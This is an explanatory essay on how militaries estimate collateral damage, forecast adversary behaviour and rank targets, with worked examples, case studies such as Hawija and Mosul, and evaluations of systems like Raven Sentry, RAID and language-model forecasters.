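The programme also collects records of real attacks, partly to check whether the tools predict correctly. DOT&E reported that it automatically collected more than 90,000 strike products for analysis in fiscal 2023. By 2025 the programme's staff were linking their strike database to other military systems to gather mission reports and video from the Middle East and Africa. The 2025 report describes this collection at length but gives no figure for how closely predicted damage matched actual damage.

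### Estimating harm to people nearby

A collateral damage estimate is a forecast, made before an attack, of harm to civilians and civilian objects. It uses the same weapon data as the kill probability but applies them to everything around the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), released under the Freedom of Information Act, describes the American method in detail. Newer versions have replaced it, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) kept its five basic questions, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) still issue a standard syllabus for training analysts in the method.

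Four of the five questions require predictions: whether the object is the intended target, whether any civilians or protected objects are within range of the weapon's effects, whether a different weapon or method would spare them, and how many people the attack would otherwise hurt. The fifth is whether that harm would be excessive, which is a legal judgement that calculation can't settle.

Analysts start with a rough, cautious estimate and refine it only if they have to. For each weapon or group of weapons, they look up a radius that covers its harmful effects and likely error, draw it around the target, and check what lies inside. If the area contains nothing civilian, they rate the risk as low and stop. Otherwise they go to the next level, where a more specific analysis usually gives a smaller radius. In the following example, which uses invented distances, the nearest house is 150 m from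 the launcher.

| Level | What the radius covers | Radius | Is the house inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the inventory | 600 m | Yes |
| 2 | Guided weapons in general | 350 m | Yes |
| 3 | The chosen warhead and fuse | 200 m | Yes |
| 4 | The chosen warhead, exploding underground or inside the target, against the house's type of construction | 100 m | No |

The analysts can stop at level 4, but the pilot must attack from an approved direction, with a delayed fuse and either that warhead or one with a smaller radius. Direction matters because bombs tend to land beyond the aim point and throw most of their fragments forward. Each restriction makes the attack safer for the people in the house but may make it less likely to succeed or more dangerous for the crew. If the house were 80 m away, the analysts would go on to level 5 and estimate casualties.

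The radius includes an allowance for error based on the distance within which 90% of munitions land. That distance is about 1.8 times the CEP under the formula given earlier. Specialists combine it with the error in the target's location by squaring both, adding the squares and taking the square root. If the weapon's error is 9 m and the location error is 12 m, the total is 15 m. Better guidance that cut the weapon's error to 3 m would reduce the total only to about 12 m.

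An attack with a low rating can still hurt people. For the first three levels, the Joint Chiefs set the boundary where a person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious or lethal wound. If 20 people stood just outside it and each had a 5% chance, an average of one would be seriously wounded or killed. The true risk may be smaller, since the published method rounds the radii up.

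### Counting people nobody has seen

At level 5, analysts need to know how many people will be in each building. They can rarely count them, so they use population density tables that regional commands compile for their own areas. The tables give the number of people per 1,000 square feet in each kind of building by day, by night and during special events. If intelligence staff have watched the building and know its daily routine, analysts use that information instead. Under the 2009 rules, imagery for an estimate could be no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed.

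For each building, the casualty estimate is the affected floor area in thousands of square feet, multiplied by the population density and a casualty factor. The factor is 1 if any part of the building is within the inner half of the radius, and 0.25 if the building touches only the outer half. Suppose 4,000 square feet of an apartment block lie inside the radius, and the table gives three people per 1,000 square feet at night and one by day. If the block touches only the outer half, the estimate is 4 × 3 × 0.25, or three casualties, at night and one by day. If any part is within the inner half, the estimates are twelve and four. Moving the aim point by a metre could therefore quadruple the estimate while hardly changing the danger. The method is simple because the Joint Chiefs wanted one that different analysts could repeat quickly, with or without a computer.

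The weapon data in this calculation may come from years of testing, but the neighbourhood's population density is closer to an informed guess. Families take in relatives who have fled from elsewhere, or spend the night in whichever building has a cellar, so a population table from before the fighting can be wrong by a large factor. Even with a perfect blast model, that whole error would carry through to the result.

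The method also leaves out some people and events. It counts people walking past and cars on the road only if analysts can predict them, as they might for rush-hour traffic or a football match. It assumes that weapons work as designed and that crews deliver them as planned, so the estimate excludes a bomb whose guidance fails, although the radius allows for ordinary scatter. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs acknowledged that nobody had yet characterised the debris that a blast throws out, although troops had seen it cause significant harm. Engineers were still working on this in fiscal 2025, when they detonated a munition buried beneath a two-storey building to measure the debris, according to DOT&E.

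In 2015 the American-led coalition bombed a factory in Hawija, Iraq, where the Islamic State group made car bombs. The damage estimate left out secondary explosions. The Intercept (2022) reports that it named a shed as the only civilian structure the weapons would affect. A secondary explosion then devastated the surrounding neighbourhood. The official in charge of targets wrote afterwards that secondary effects are "impossible to estimate with any level of accuracy".

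That claim is too strong. The coalition did not know how much explosive was in the factory, but it knew that the factory made bombs, so analysts could have calculated the damage for one, five and twenty tonnes and shown the commander all three results. The range would have been wide, but much more informative than a prediction that only a shed would be damaged.

The Joint Chiefs warn that the method "does not predict the actual outcome" and that nobody should present its result as an expected casualty count. This makes the figure hard to use in an expected-utility sum, which needs an average. Some parts of the method, such as the rounded radii, raise the figure, while others, such as the omission of passers-by, lower it. Only a comparison with real attacks can show which effect is larger.

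### Predictions compared with results

Public comparisons of this kind are scarce. The nearest thing to an overall accuracy figure comes from *Guest Post*, an article on the website Lawfare in which McNeal, a law professor, summarizes his research into American targeting. At U.S. Central Command, which was then running the war in Afghanistan, civilian casualties occurred in fewer than 1% of the pre-planned operations that followed the method. The cause was a failure to identify the target correctly in 70% of those cases and a weapon malfunction in 22%. In the remaining 8%, a commander had expected the harm and accepted it.

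If these figures are right, the method works very well for the attacks it is meant for, and most of the remaining harm comes from causes the estimate does not cover. But McNeal does not say how many operations the figures cover or over what period. The figures also count operations that caused casualties, not the number of casualties, so an attack that killed one person would count the same as one that killed a hundred.

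The three causes add up to 100%, which is odd because it leaves out attacks in which the target was correct, the weapon worked, and civilians nobody knew about died nearby. Such cases may have been counted as failed identification, there may have been none, or the military may not have found out about them.

In one such case, an attack in Mosul, Iraq, on 17 March 2017, the planners correctly predicted what the bomb would do to its targets but were wrong about what was in the building. Defense Daily reported in 2021, from military documents, that an American aircraft dropped one guided bomb on two snipers on the second floor. The bomb killed both. According to the Pentagon, it also set off explosives that the Islamic State group had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. Planners made no collateral damage estimate for the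 building just before the attack, because the snipers were an immediate threat to Iraqi troops within 65 m and earlier observation had suggested that few civilians were likely to be there. The investigating officer concluded that the commander would have refused permission if he had known how many people were inside.

Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, thinks the problem extends beyond one attack. In *Civilian Casualties*, a 2018 Just Security article, he and a co-author wrote that the estimation process "has never been calibrated with real world data". They proposed comparing estimates with results to find the situations in which the process goes wrong. They noted that this could also show that analysts often overestimate the harm in some kinds of attack, in which case better estimates would give commanders more freedom. Lewis told Defense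 Daily that attacks on buildings regularly caused casualties that nobody had anticipated during approval, and that there was no real answer to how effective DCiDE was.

The Pentagon disputes this criticism and told Defense Daily that it routinely updates the method using analysis of weapons and strikes. Both sides may be partly right. The tens of thousands of strike records show that the military collects data on what its weapons do. But casualty estimates are harder to check than building damage, because one photograph can show whether a building collapsed but not who was inside.

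The records are weakest for that second kind of check. The monitoring group Airwars has tracked at least 8,198 civilian deaths from the coalition's actions against the Islamic State group, while the coalition has admitted 1,437 casualties, less than a fifth as many. Just Security's article notes that independent counts can be too high, just as official ones tend to be too low. Still, *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, a New York Times investigation published in December 2021, reports that journalists found hundreds of uncounted deaths when they visited a sample of attack sites, which included both cases the military had dismissed and cases it had accepted as credible. The investigation also describes American bombs as hitting their targets with "near-unerring accuracy".

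These figures compare one count made after the attacks with another, so they don't directly measure the accuracy of predictions. They matter because calibrating a model requires correct results. If the official count misses most of the deaths, a model trained on it will predict too few, and its predictions will seem accurate when checked against the same count.

A fair comparison also has to account for which attacks go ahead. Suppose every building in a district contains four people, and analysts estimate two for half of the buildings and six for the other half. Their average estimate is right. But if commanders approve only attacks with an estimate below three, every approved attack hits a building with twice as many people as predicted. Approving attacks with low estimates favors underestimates, so even an unbiased method will seem to undercount people in the attacks that take place. Researchers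 could correct for this if they also had the estimates for refused attacks and could find out who was in those buildings.

### Faster models

In 2021 Central Command told Defense Daily that its method of estimating collateral damage was not an algorithm or a computer program, and that tools such as DCiDE needed direct input from trained analysts. Estimating collateral damage, the task most suited to machines, still depended heavily on people, partly because someone had to decide what each building was and who might be in it.

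Machine learning can make physical simulations much faster. To simulate a blast among buildings, a conventional program divides the space into small cells and solves the equations of gas flow for each cell at each moment. Any change to the explosive or the buildings requires a new simulation. *A Deep Surrogate Model for Robust and Generalizable Long-Term Blast Wave Prediction* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to imitate such simulations. The model receives the pressures at several recent moments, the time since the explosion, the distance of every point from the explosive, and a map of the buildings. It predicts the pressures at the next moment, then uses that prediction as an input for the following one.

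Small errors can build up in such a chain, but the model's predictions still accounted for more than 89% of the variation in pressure on average over 280 steps, for building layouts that were not in the training data. The model was about 100 times faster than the conventional simulation.

At that speed, analysts could try a hundred combinations of aim point, bomb size and quantity of stored explosive in the time one simulation used to take, and give the commander a range that reflects the uncertainty instead of a single number. Commanders need such a range in a case like Hawija, although someone would still have to judge how likely each quantity of explosive was.

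The comparison has two weaknesses. Jing and colleagues checked the model against simulations rather than measurements of real explosions, so the model would reproduce any error in the simulations. An average over a whole district can also hide a large error at one wall, and the pressure on that wall determines whether the building stands.

Learned models may also help people to assess damage afterwards. *A Mamba-Based Multimodal Network for Multiscale Blast-Induced Rapid Structural Damage Assessment* (2026) combines satellite images from before and after the 2020 explosion in the port of Beirut with a simulation of the blast as 500 tonnes of TNT. There were few labelled examples from Beirut, so the researchers first trained their model on images from 19 other disasters and then adapted it. A similar system could check predicted damage to buildings after an air attack much faster than analysts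 can, but it would not show how many people were inside.

Lewis and his co-author hoped in 2018 that machine learning would help with the less certain part by finding patterns in where civilians are. They noted that the military puts more effort into sensors and analysis for identifying combatants than into learning how civilians live around them. A model trained to predict who is in a building would need data on how civilians live. Without those data, faster blast models would improve only the part of the estimate that is already the most reliable.

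### A precise attack on the wrong object

A kill probability, however accurate, doesn't measure whether planners have identified the target correctly. McNeal gives the example of a bomb that will kill everyone in Rooms 1 and 2 and nobody in Room 3. Planners can use a smaller bomb, or set it off in the far corner of Room 1, so that the people in Room 2 also survive. But if the fighters have moved to Room 3 and civilians are now in Room 1, the calculation is still correct and the bomb kills the civilians.

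Misidentifying the target may be the most common way for the process to fail. In 2009 the Joint Chiefs wrote that, according to recent reports from operations, most collateral damage incidents resulted from misidentified targets. McNeal's 70% figure is consistent with that, although both may draw on the same military records. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a hope that AI will make the vetting of targets faster and more accurate. If it does, it could prevent more deaths than any improvement to a blast model, but identification lacks the advantages that make weapon effects easy to compute. The enemy disguises real targets and builds false ones, and an attack may leave nothing to confirm what the target was.

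Better weapons can even make this kind of mistake worse. Suppose planners think there is a 70% chance that an object is a launcher and a 30% chance that it is a civilian lorry, which the bomb would destroy just as easily. With a kill probability of 0.8, the attack has a 56% chance of destroying a launcher and a 24% chance of destroying a lorry. If engineers raise the kill probability to 0.9, both chances rise, to 63% and 27%. Only better evidence about the object can raise the chance of destroying a launcher while lowering the chance of destroying a lorry.

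## Forecasting what the adversary will do

A pilot sent to attack the launcher near the besieged town needs to know whether its crew will still be there when she arrives. The troops guarding the town's airstrip want to know whether the enemy will attack it tonight. If the commander moves the supply flights to another route, someone has to judge where the enemy will send its remaining launchers in response. These questions differ in how much data is available to answer them and in how easily the enemy can make the predictions wrong.

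### Where a force is heading

Extrapolating movement starts from a series of sightings, a map of the roads and some knowledge of what the vehicles can do. The simplest method assumes that a convoy will keep moving as it was when last seen. A convoy last seen driving at 30 km/h should be 5 km further along the road after ten minutes. If that speed could be wrong by 5 km/h either way, the forecast could be wrong by about 0.8 km after ten minutes and 5 km after an hour. Junctions add to the uncertainty, because a convoy with a 0.8 chance of staying on the main road at each junction has only a 0.51 chance of still being on it after three. For anything beyond the next few minutes, the output should therefore be a map of probabilities instead of a single point.

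Each new sighting corrects the forecast. Tracking software weights the two by their precision, measured as the inverse of the squared error. Suppose the forecast is typically wrong by 800 m and the new sighting by 400 m. The sighting gets four times the weight, and the combined estimate is typically wrong by about 360 m, less than either alone.

This works well over short periods because a loaded lorry cannot double its speed or drive through a river. Over a day, the driver's orders matter much more than these physical limits.

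Analysts can study the overall pattern of a whole army's movement instead of following individual vehicles. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026) describes a model that one of its advisers, Talia Beech, originally built to estimate where endangered birds gather and how many there are. Applied to Russian forces, the model analyses the density and direction of their activity. In June 2026 NATO was helping to add it to DELTA, a command system with more than 200,000 Ukrainian military users. NATO gives no figure for its accuracy. The mathematics of estimating a population from partial sightings may transfer well, but Russian forces, unlike birds, can change their movements because they are being analysed. NATO says it wants them to know that this analysis is possible, which gives them a reason to move differently.

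### Where and when an attack will come

To estimate the chance of an attack, analysts divide an area into places and time into periods, and give each combination a probability. They start from the base rate and adjust it for clues that have tended to come before attacks. Suppose insurgents attack 10 of a country's 200 district centres in an average week, a base rate of 5%, and that online threats against a district and unusual traffic at a known meeting place are each three times as common before an attack as at other times. If both clues appear, each multiplies the odds by three, so odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19, a probability of about 32%. This assumes that the clues are independent. If a militant's funeral caused both the threats and the traffic, counting them separately would overstate the danger.

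Raven Sentry, a system that American intelligence officers began developing in Afghanistan in 2019, produced warnings that particular district or provincial centres were at risk of attack. Thomas Spahr, who had served on the intelligence staff there, described it in a 2024 article, *Raven Sentry*, in the U.S. Army War College's journal Parameters. The team was losing sources of information as troops left, so it relied mainly on unclassified data such as news reports, social media, commercial satellite images and weather. It also used records of past attacks, some from the Soviet war of the 1980s. Attacks were more likely in dry weather, at temperatures above 4°C and when there was little moonlight. By October 2020 the system's accuracy had reached about 70%, which Spahr considered similar to that of human analysts, though the software was much faster. The project ended with the American withdrawal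 in 2021.

The 70% is hard to interpret without knowing what a simpler method would have scored. If insurgents attacked the same few districts every month, simply repeating last month's list might have done nearly as well.

Acting on warnings also distorts the record of how accurate they were. Suppose a system issues ten warnings, and seven of the attacks would have happened if nobody had responded. If commanders reinforce all ten places and the insurgents call off half of their attacks, only three or four take place. The system then appears to be about 35% accurate, although its forecasts were 70% accurate and prevented several attacks. A fair test would need some warnings on which nobody acted, perhaps for places too remote to reinforce, but insurgents may behave differently there.

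The war in Ukraine produces far more data. Each day the two sides launch thousands of drones at each other, according to Reuters' *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026). Shpodareva's *AI trained to predict Russian drone attacks* (2026) describes a forecasting model, developed with NATO, that the Ukrainian defence ministry announced in October 2026. The model uses past data, the weather and the current situation to estimate when and where drone attacks will come, how intense they will be and which types of drone Russia will use. The ministry says that the model has passed checks on real data and is ready to be built into the army's systems, but the announcement includes no accuracy figure. Ukraine has also set up a defence AI centre with British backing, and Euromaidan Press' *What is inside Ukraine’s new defense AI hub* (2026) reports that the centre is meant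 to turn battlefield data into predictions of Russian moves.

So much data should help, as long as the patterns last. A senior Ukrainian air defence commander told Reuters he was worried about Russia's growing use of AI to plan drone and missile attacks on cities, which could make each one much faster to plan. If Russian planners can rearrange attacks faster, earlier attacks become less useful for predicting the next one.

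Language models can draw on news reports that nobody has turned into tables. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) sets out a test of GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 on conflicts in the Horn of Africa and the Middle East from 2020 to 2024. The models forecast trends and deaths, first from their training alone and then with three months of recent news and conflict data. Any test on past years is weaker if the model's training text already includes the outcome, as it may.

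### What the enemy will do in reply

The software has to predict how the enemy will reply to a move that one's own side has not yet made, so a record of past behaviour is not enough. The inputs are each side's capabilities and goals, and what the terrain allows. The software tries out a move, works out how the enemy might reply, then looks for counters to those replies, much as a chess program does. It produces a likely sequence of enemy actions for each option.

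*Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) explains how CADET, an early planning tool for U.S. Army brigades, used stored rules instead of comparing different replies the enemy might make. For example, if a plan had one unit passing through another's lines, a rule searched for enemy artillery within range, added an artillery attack to the plan and set off a search for a counteraction. People can easily mistake such standard responses for foresight. The officers who graded CADET's plans did not think it paid too little attention to the enemy, and the plans seemed to them to look several moves ahead.

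In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a more ambitious programme called RAID, short for Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making. One part of the software inferred the mood and aims of each enemy team from its behaviour. Another searched through moves and countermoves for both sides, and a third looked for feints. The software then showed predicted enemy movements on a map and recommended moves for friendly forces.

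Ownby and Kott (2006), in *Reading the Mind of the Enemy*, report two experiments held in 2005. In each simulated battle, a commander with 18 infantry teams and five armoured vehicles fought 20 teams of insurgents in a city. Five experienced wargamers controlled the insurgents and did not know whether they were facing RAID or people. The commander fought every battle twice from the same starting positions, once with RAID's predictions and once with those of four experts, two in operations and two in intelligence. The two battles were several days apart, and the order varied. Every 15 minutes the organisers paused the fighting to give the commander new predictions for the next 30 minutes.

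The commander scored higher with RAID in 11 of 18 pairs. In the second experiment the average scores were 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the experts. These results are only weak evidence that RAID was better than the experts. If the two were equally good, RAID would still score higher in at least 11 of 18 pairs about 24% of the time, and Ownby and Kott report a statistical significance of 81% for the difference in averages, well below the usual 95%. The commanders also had to follow RAID's general recommendations, so a higher score might reflect good advice more than good prediction.

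The direct measurements of prediction are more convincing. RAID's errors in predicting where enemy teams would go were on average half as large as the experts'. RAID also identified demoralised teams 10 to 15 minutes sooner than the experts. It detected four of the insurgents' nine feints and the experts detected three, a difference too small to mean much.

But both sides could see the position, strength and movement of every team throughout, whereas real insurgents hide. A program that never loses track of 20 teams has a large advantage when it can see all of them. Ownby and Kott planned to cut the initial information to about 25% in the next phase.

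Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015), in *Kinetic and Cyber*, reviewed the whole programme, which ran until 2008. They measured errors in estimated enemy positions with a figure similar to a bomb's circular error probable, and found that commanders got better results when those errors were smaller. The software's errors were again smaller on average than the staff's. The staff tended to settle on a pattern they had learned and discount evidence against it, which led to gross errors when the insurgents tried something new. The staff were also less accurate when they conferred more, perhaps because conferring used up attention.

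This is nearly the opposite of the usual objection, that machines are limited to past patterns while people can recognise something new. RAID had an advantage here because it worked out what the insurgents could do next instead of relying only on what they had done before. A model trained only on past attacks would not have this advantage. RAID is also 20 years old, so it is more useful as an example of how to run such a test than as a guide to current software.

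### Why bombs are easier

An analyst who wants to know whether a particular enemy attacks airstrips after losing a launcher may find only three comparable cases. If an attack followed in two of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true chance of an attack runs from about 9% to 99%. A weapons engineer who is unsure about a fuse can test 20 more, but the analyst has no way to produce more cases. More computing power cannot narrow the range much, because it does not supply the missing cases either.

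The enemy can also tamper with the evidence. Suppose lorries gather behind the enemy's lines before 80% of attacks and on 20% of other nights. Seeing them multiplies the odds of an attack by four and raises a 5% chance to about 17%. If the enemy starts sending empty lorries so that they gather on 80% of other nights too, seeing them leaves the chance at 5%, but a model trained on the old pattern will still output about 17%. The ICRC warns that deliberately unpredictable and deceptive behaviour can quickly make training data obsolete. Spahr expects adversaries to learn to feed false data to systems like Raven Sentry, and compares this with Iraqi insurgents who burned tyres to obscure the view from American aircraft.

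Finally, the enemy adapts, even if it does not know that any software exists. If raids along one road keep failing, the raiders will try another.

### A forecast that defeats itself

A simple game shows how adaptation affects a forecast. Suppose enemy raiders can reach the airstrip by route A, which leads to the fuel store, or by route B, which leads to parked lorries. The defender has enough troops to guard only one route each night, and neither side knows the other's choice in advance. The table gives the attacker's gain, which is also the defender's loss.

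| | Attacker takes A | Attacker takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Defender guards A** | 0 | 1 |
| **Defender guards B** | 3 | 0 |

Guarding A every night would be a mistake, because the attacker would always take B. The defender does better by choosing at random. Let g be the chance of guarding A. The attacker then gains 3(1 − g) on average by taking A and g by taking B. If one of these is larger, the attacker can take advantage of it, so the defender should make them equal:

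3(1 − g) = g, which gives g = 3/4.

The attacker has the same problem. Let a be the chance that it takes A. The defender loses 1 − a on average by guarding A and 3a by guarding B. These are equal when a = 1/4. In equilibrium, the defender guards A three nights in four and the attacker takes it on only one raid in four. Neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. The average loss is 0.75 per raid.

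Most raids come by B because the defender also knows that the fuel store is worth three times as much as the other target. An analyst who considered only the targets' value would expect most raids to come by A.

Suppose software counts 100 raids, finds that 75 came by B, and correctly forecasts a 75% chance of B for the next one. If the commander responds by guarding B every night, the attacker will soon notice and switch to A. The forecast will then be wrong, and the attacker will gain 3 each time instead of 0.75.

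The forecast also depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose the raiders are short of lorries and value the two targets equally, at 1 point each. Against a defender who guards A three nights in four, they expect to gain 0.25 by taking A and 0.75 by taking B, so they take B every time. The roads, troops and weapons are the same as before, but the chance of a raid via A has dropped from 25% to zero. Predicting a reply therefore involves the enemy's valuation of the targets, not the commander's.

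The defender can do fairly well without a forecast. Guarding A on three nights in four limits the average loss to 0.75 whichever route the attacker takes, provided the defender's losses are still 3 and 1. The defender has to choose the nights at random, because raiders could learn a fixed rota.

A forecast is useful against an enemy who has not yet adapted. If the raiders were taking each route half the time, guarding A every night would cut the average loss to 0.5. Once they noticed and always took B, the average loss would rise to 1. Relying on the forecast lowers the loss by 0.25 per raid at first and raises it by 0.25 afterwards, so the forecast's value depends on how quickly the enemy learns. Real raiders may never work out an equilibrium, but they can still learn from failure, and they may watch the guards before choosing a route.

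### Formulas, experts and language models

DeWees and colleagues would have machines estimate probabilities because, they argue, people do it badly. The evidence for this long predates machine learning. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared expert judgement with simple statistical formulas on questions such as who would do well in training or break parole. The formulas did at least as well in almost all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, examined 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts were clearly better in only a small minority of the studies.

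Meehl also recognised an exception. A formula might give a man a 90% chance of going to the cinema on his usual night, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Such cases are rare in most of the fields Meehl reviewed, but they may be common in war, where an enemy will try to create them. People also see exceptions where there are none, which is why letting experts override a formula freely often makes predictions less accurate.

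International politics is closer to war than parole decisions are. As Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. He then collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical extrapolation. Later tournaments funded by American intelligence agencies showed that some people forecast much better than those experts had. Tetlock and his colleagues called the best of them superforecasters.

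Researchers usually score such forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in 2025 the best language model averaged 0.101 on the institute's ForecastBench test and superforecasters averaged 0.081. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one ranked above them on questions from prediction markets.

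Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human side of this comparison dates from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, but the objection is fair, and the institute acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, avoids the problem by comparing ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasters on the same questions in a live contest. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is far too little to distinguish from luck. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

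### From tournaments to war

The best AI systems now match some of the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions. The case for software is stronger in an army, where the alternative would usually be a tired duty officer rather than a superforecaster. Some of the evidence concerns war, because ForecastBench includes questions generated from ACLED, a database of political violence.

These results apply best to questions like the one Raven Sentry tried to answer, in which similar events happen often and someone records them. They apply less well to the enemy's response, because a forecasting tournament has little effect on the events it covers, while acting on a military forecast can change what the enemy does. Tournament forecasters also have published news and a clear rule for settling each question, while a headquarters may have only minutes, fragments of information and no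 way to find out afterwards what the enemy intended.

A commander often needs a conditional forecast, such as whether the enemy will move its launchers south if the supply flights move south. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test about a year earlier. Researchers he spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems were improving but still behind top superforecasters on such questions. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a commander about cause. If the supply flights usually move south after the launchers have started to, past data will show the two moving together even though the flights did not cause the launchers to move.

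Unlike history, a simulation can show what would have happened if the flights had stayed where they were. For *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilisations compete. They paused eight games, replayed each one 1,000 times from that point with different random events, and counted how often each outcome occurred. Then they asked 24 language models to estimate those frequencies from a written report on the game.

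On events of middling probability, the best model's forecasts were typically off by about 32 percentage points, while forecasts based only on how often the same thing had happened in the other games were off by about 27. When the researchers revealed a fact about what happened next, the models usually adjusted their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount, and none beat a baseline that ignored the new fact. In a separate simulation of an epidemic, all 23 models compared beat a baseline that ignored the effect of a vaccine. The questions were too different for a strict comparison, but the epidemic may have been easier to forecast because a virus follows fixed rules and does not compete for territory.

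The game results probably understate what the best forecasting systems can do, since Lee and colleagues mostly ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings. The baseline also drew on thousands of replays of similar wars, which no army has. Still, the models overestimated the chance of rare events, an error that would matter a good deal to the troops at the airstrip. For events that occurred in at most 5% of the replays, and in about 2% on average, the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%. Selecting only rare events exaggerates this error somewhat, because any imperfect forecaster's estimates for them will look too high. But a commander who reinforced every post with more than a 10% forecast chance of attack could send troops to many posts that were in almost no danger, leaving fewer for the one in real danger.

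## How planners rank targets

An air force rarely has enough aircraft and munitions for every lawful target, so planners would have to rank targets even if their forecasts were perfect. They should rank targets by target value, meaning how much the loss of each target would advance the commander's aims in the current operation at that time.

### From the aim to the list

Under the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), commanders first decide which of their objectives matter most, and each target's priority depends on the objective it serves. A chain of cause and effect should connect every target to an objective.

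For the besieged town, the objective is to fly in supplies. Planners look for enemy systems that could prevent this, such as the air defences and the artillery within range of the airstrip. Target system analysis then breaks each system into parts. The air defences consist of radars, missile sites, command posts and fuel supplies. One of the missile sites contains the launcher, which depends on a generator. The Joint Chiefs hold that a target's real importance lies in its relationship to the other targets in its system.

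Planners then distinguish high-value targets, which the enemy commander needs to complete the mission, from high-payoff targets, whose loss would significantly help the planners' own plan succeed. If the enemy means to storm the town, its tanks, guns and ammunition depot and the bridge its shells arrive by are all high-value targets. But the planners' own plan relies on the supply flights, which the tanks don't threaten, so the high-payoff targets are the launchers, the radars and the guns that can reach the airstrip.

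If the commander decides to relieve the town by road instead, the enemy's needs stay the same, but the tanks become high-payoff targets and the launchers matter less. The commander may even want to protect the bridge, because the relief column has to cross it.

The high-value list depends on a forecast of the enemy's plan. Staff usually get from this list to the high-payoff list by wargaming, playing out their own plan against the enemy's likely replies and noting which enemy assets would wreck it. The Joint Chiefs derive high-payoff targets from the high-value list, which could leave out an asset that threatens the plan but that the enemy could easily do without, such as a small observation post overlooking the only safe approach to the airstrip.

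To judge how much a target contributes, analysts consider factors that the Joint Chiefs group under criticality and vulnerability. For a fuel depot, they would ask how much fuel it supplies, how much the enemy has in reserve, and how much of the supply the enemy could lose before its operations suffered. They would also ask how long repairs would take and how long the loss would take to affect units at the front, a delay the Joint Chiefs call "depth". If enemy units hold ten days' fuel, destroying the depot will not affect a battle on day three but may decide one on day twenty.

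Most of these factors are predictions, even though analysts use them to rank targets. The example target folder in the US Army's targeting manual, *FM 3-60* (2023), also contains predictions. Its "expectation statement" covers how badly losing the target would hurt the enemy, how long the harm would last, and how the enemy would probably react.

### Who proposes and who approves

In an army headquarters, the intelligence officer analyses targets to identify the high-value ones. Subordinate units and staff sections nominate targets, and a working group combines and ranks the nominations. The commander then approves the list of high-payoff targets, usually through a more senior board.

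In a joint operation, land, sea, air and special operations commanders each nominate targets, and the air component normally compiles the draft list. The commanders can have good reasons to disagree. For example, a land commander may want to destroy the guns shelling the troops first, while the air commander wants to start with the launchers. Staff settle most disputes directly with each other. The rest go to a joint targeting coordination board, often led by the deputy commander, and finally to the joint force commander, who approves the list or delegates approval.

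Intelligence agencies may also question whether a target is what the planners think it is. Their assessment informs the commander about the risk but doesn't limit the commander's authority to attack.

The draft list often contains more targets than the force can attack in the period, so planners draw a cut line where they expect to run out of resources. The line is an estimate, and forces may skip a target above it or attack one below it if the situation changes.

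NATO adds a political level. The North Atlantic Council, on which every member government sits, approves broad sets of targets, such as an enemy's air defences. The task force commander approves the ranked list within those sets. Especially sensitive targets go to the alliance's top military commander or the Council for approval. Any nation can refuse to let its forces take part in an attack, so a target high on the list may have to wait until another nation's aircraft are available.

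One commander approves the final target list, but the list partly results from bargaining among officers and governments with different aims. The proposal that people should judge the value of targets therefore leaves open which people should do so.

### Scoring targets by hand

Staff sometimes use a scoring aid to compare unlike targets. The best known is CARVER, which American special operations forces use. The letters stand for criticality, accessibility, recuperability, vulnerability, effect and recognizability. In the US Army's *Target Analysis Process*, analysts score every target from 1 to 10 on each factor and add up the scores without weighting them. Forces attack the targets with the highest totals first.

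The table applies the scales to an invented raid on an air defence headquarters. The two possible targets are the generator in the basement and a group of vans parked outside.

| Factor | Meaning of the highest scores | Generator | Vans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | The loss stops the site's work at once | 10 | 2 |
| Accessibility | Attackers can easily reach it or fire from a distance | 3 | 10 |
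| Recuperability | Replacing it takes a month or more | 10 | 3 |
| Vulnerability | Light weapons are enough | 4 | 10 |
| Effect | The wider consequences are overwhelmingly good | 8 | 5 |
| Recognizability | Anyone can recognise it in any conditions | 4 | 10 |
| **Total** | | **39** | **40** |

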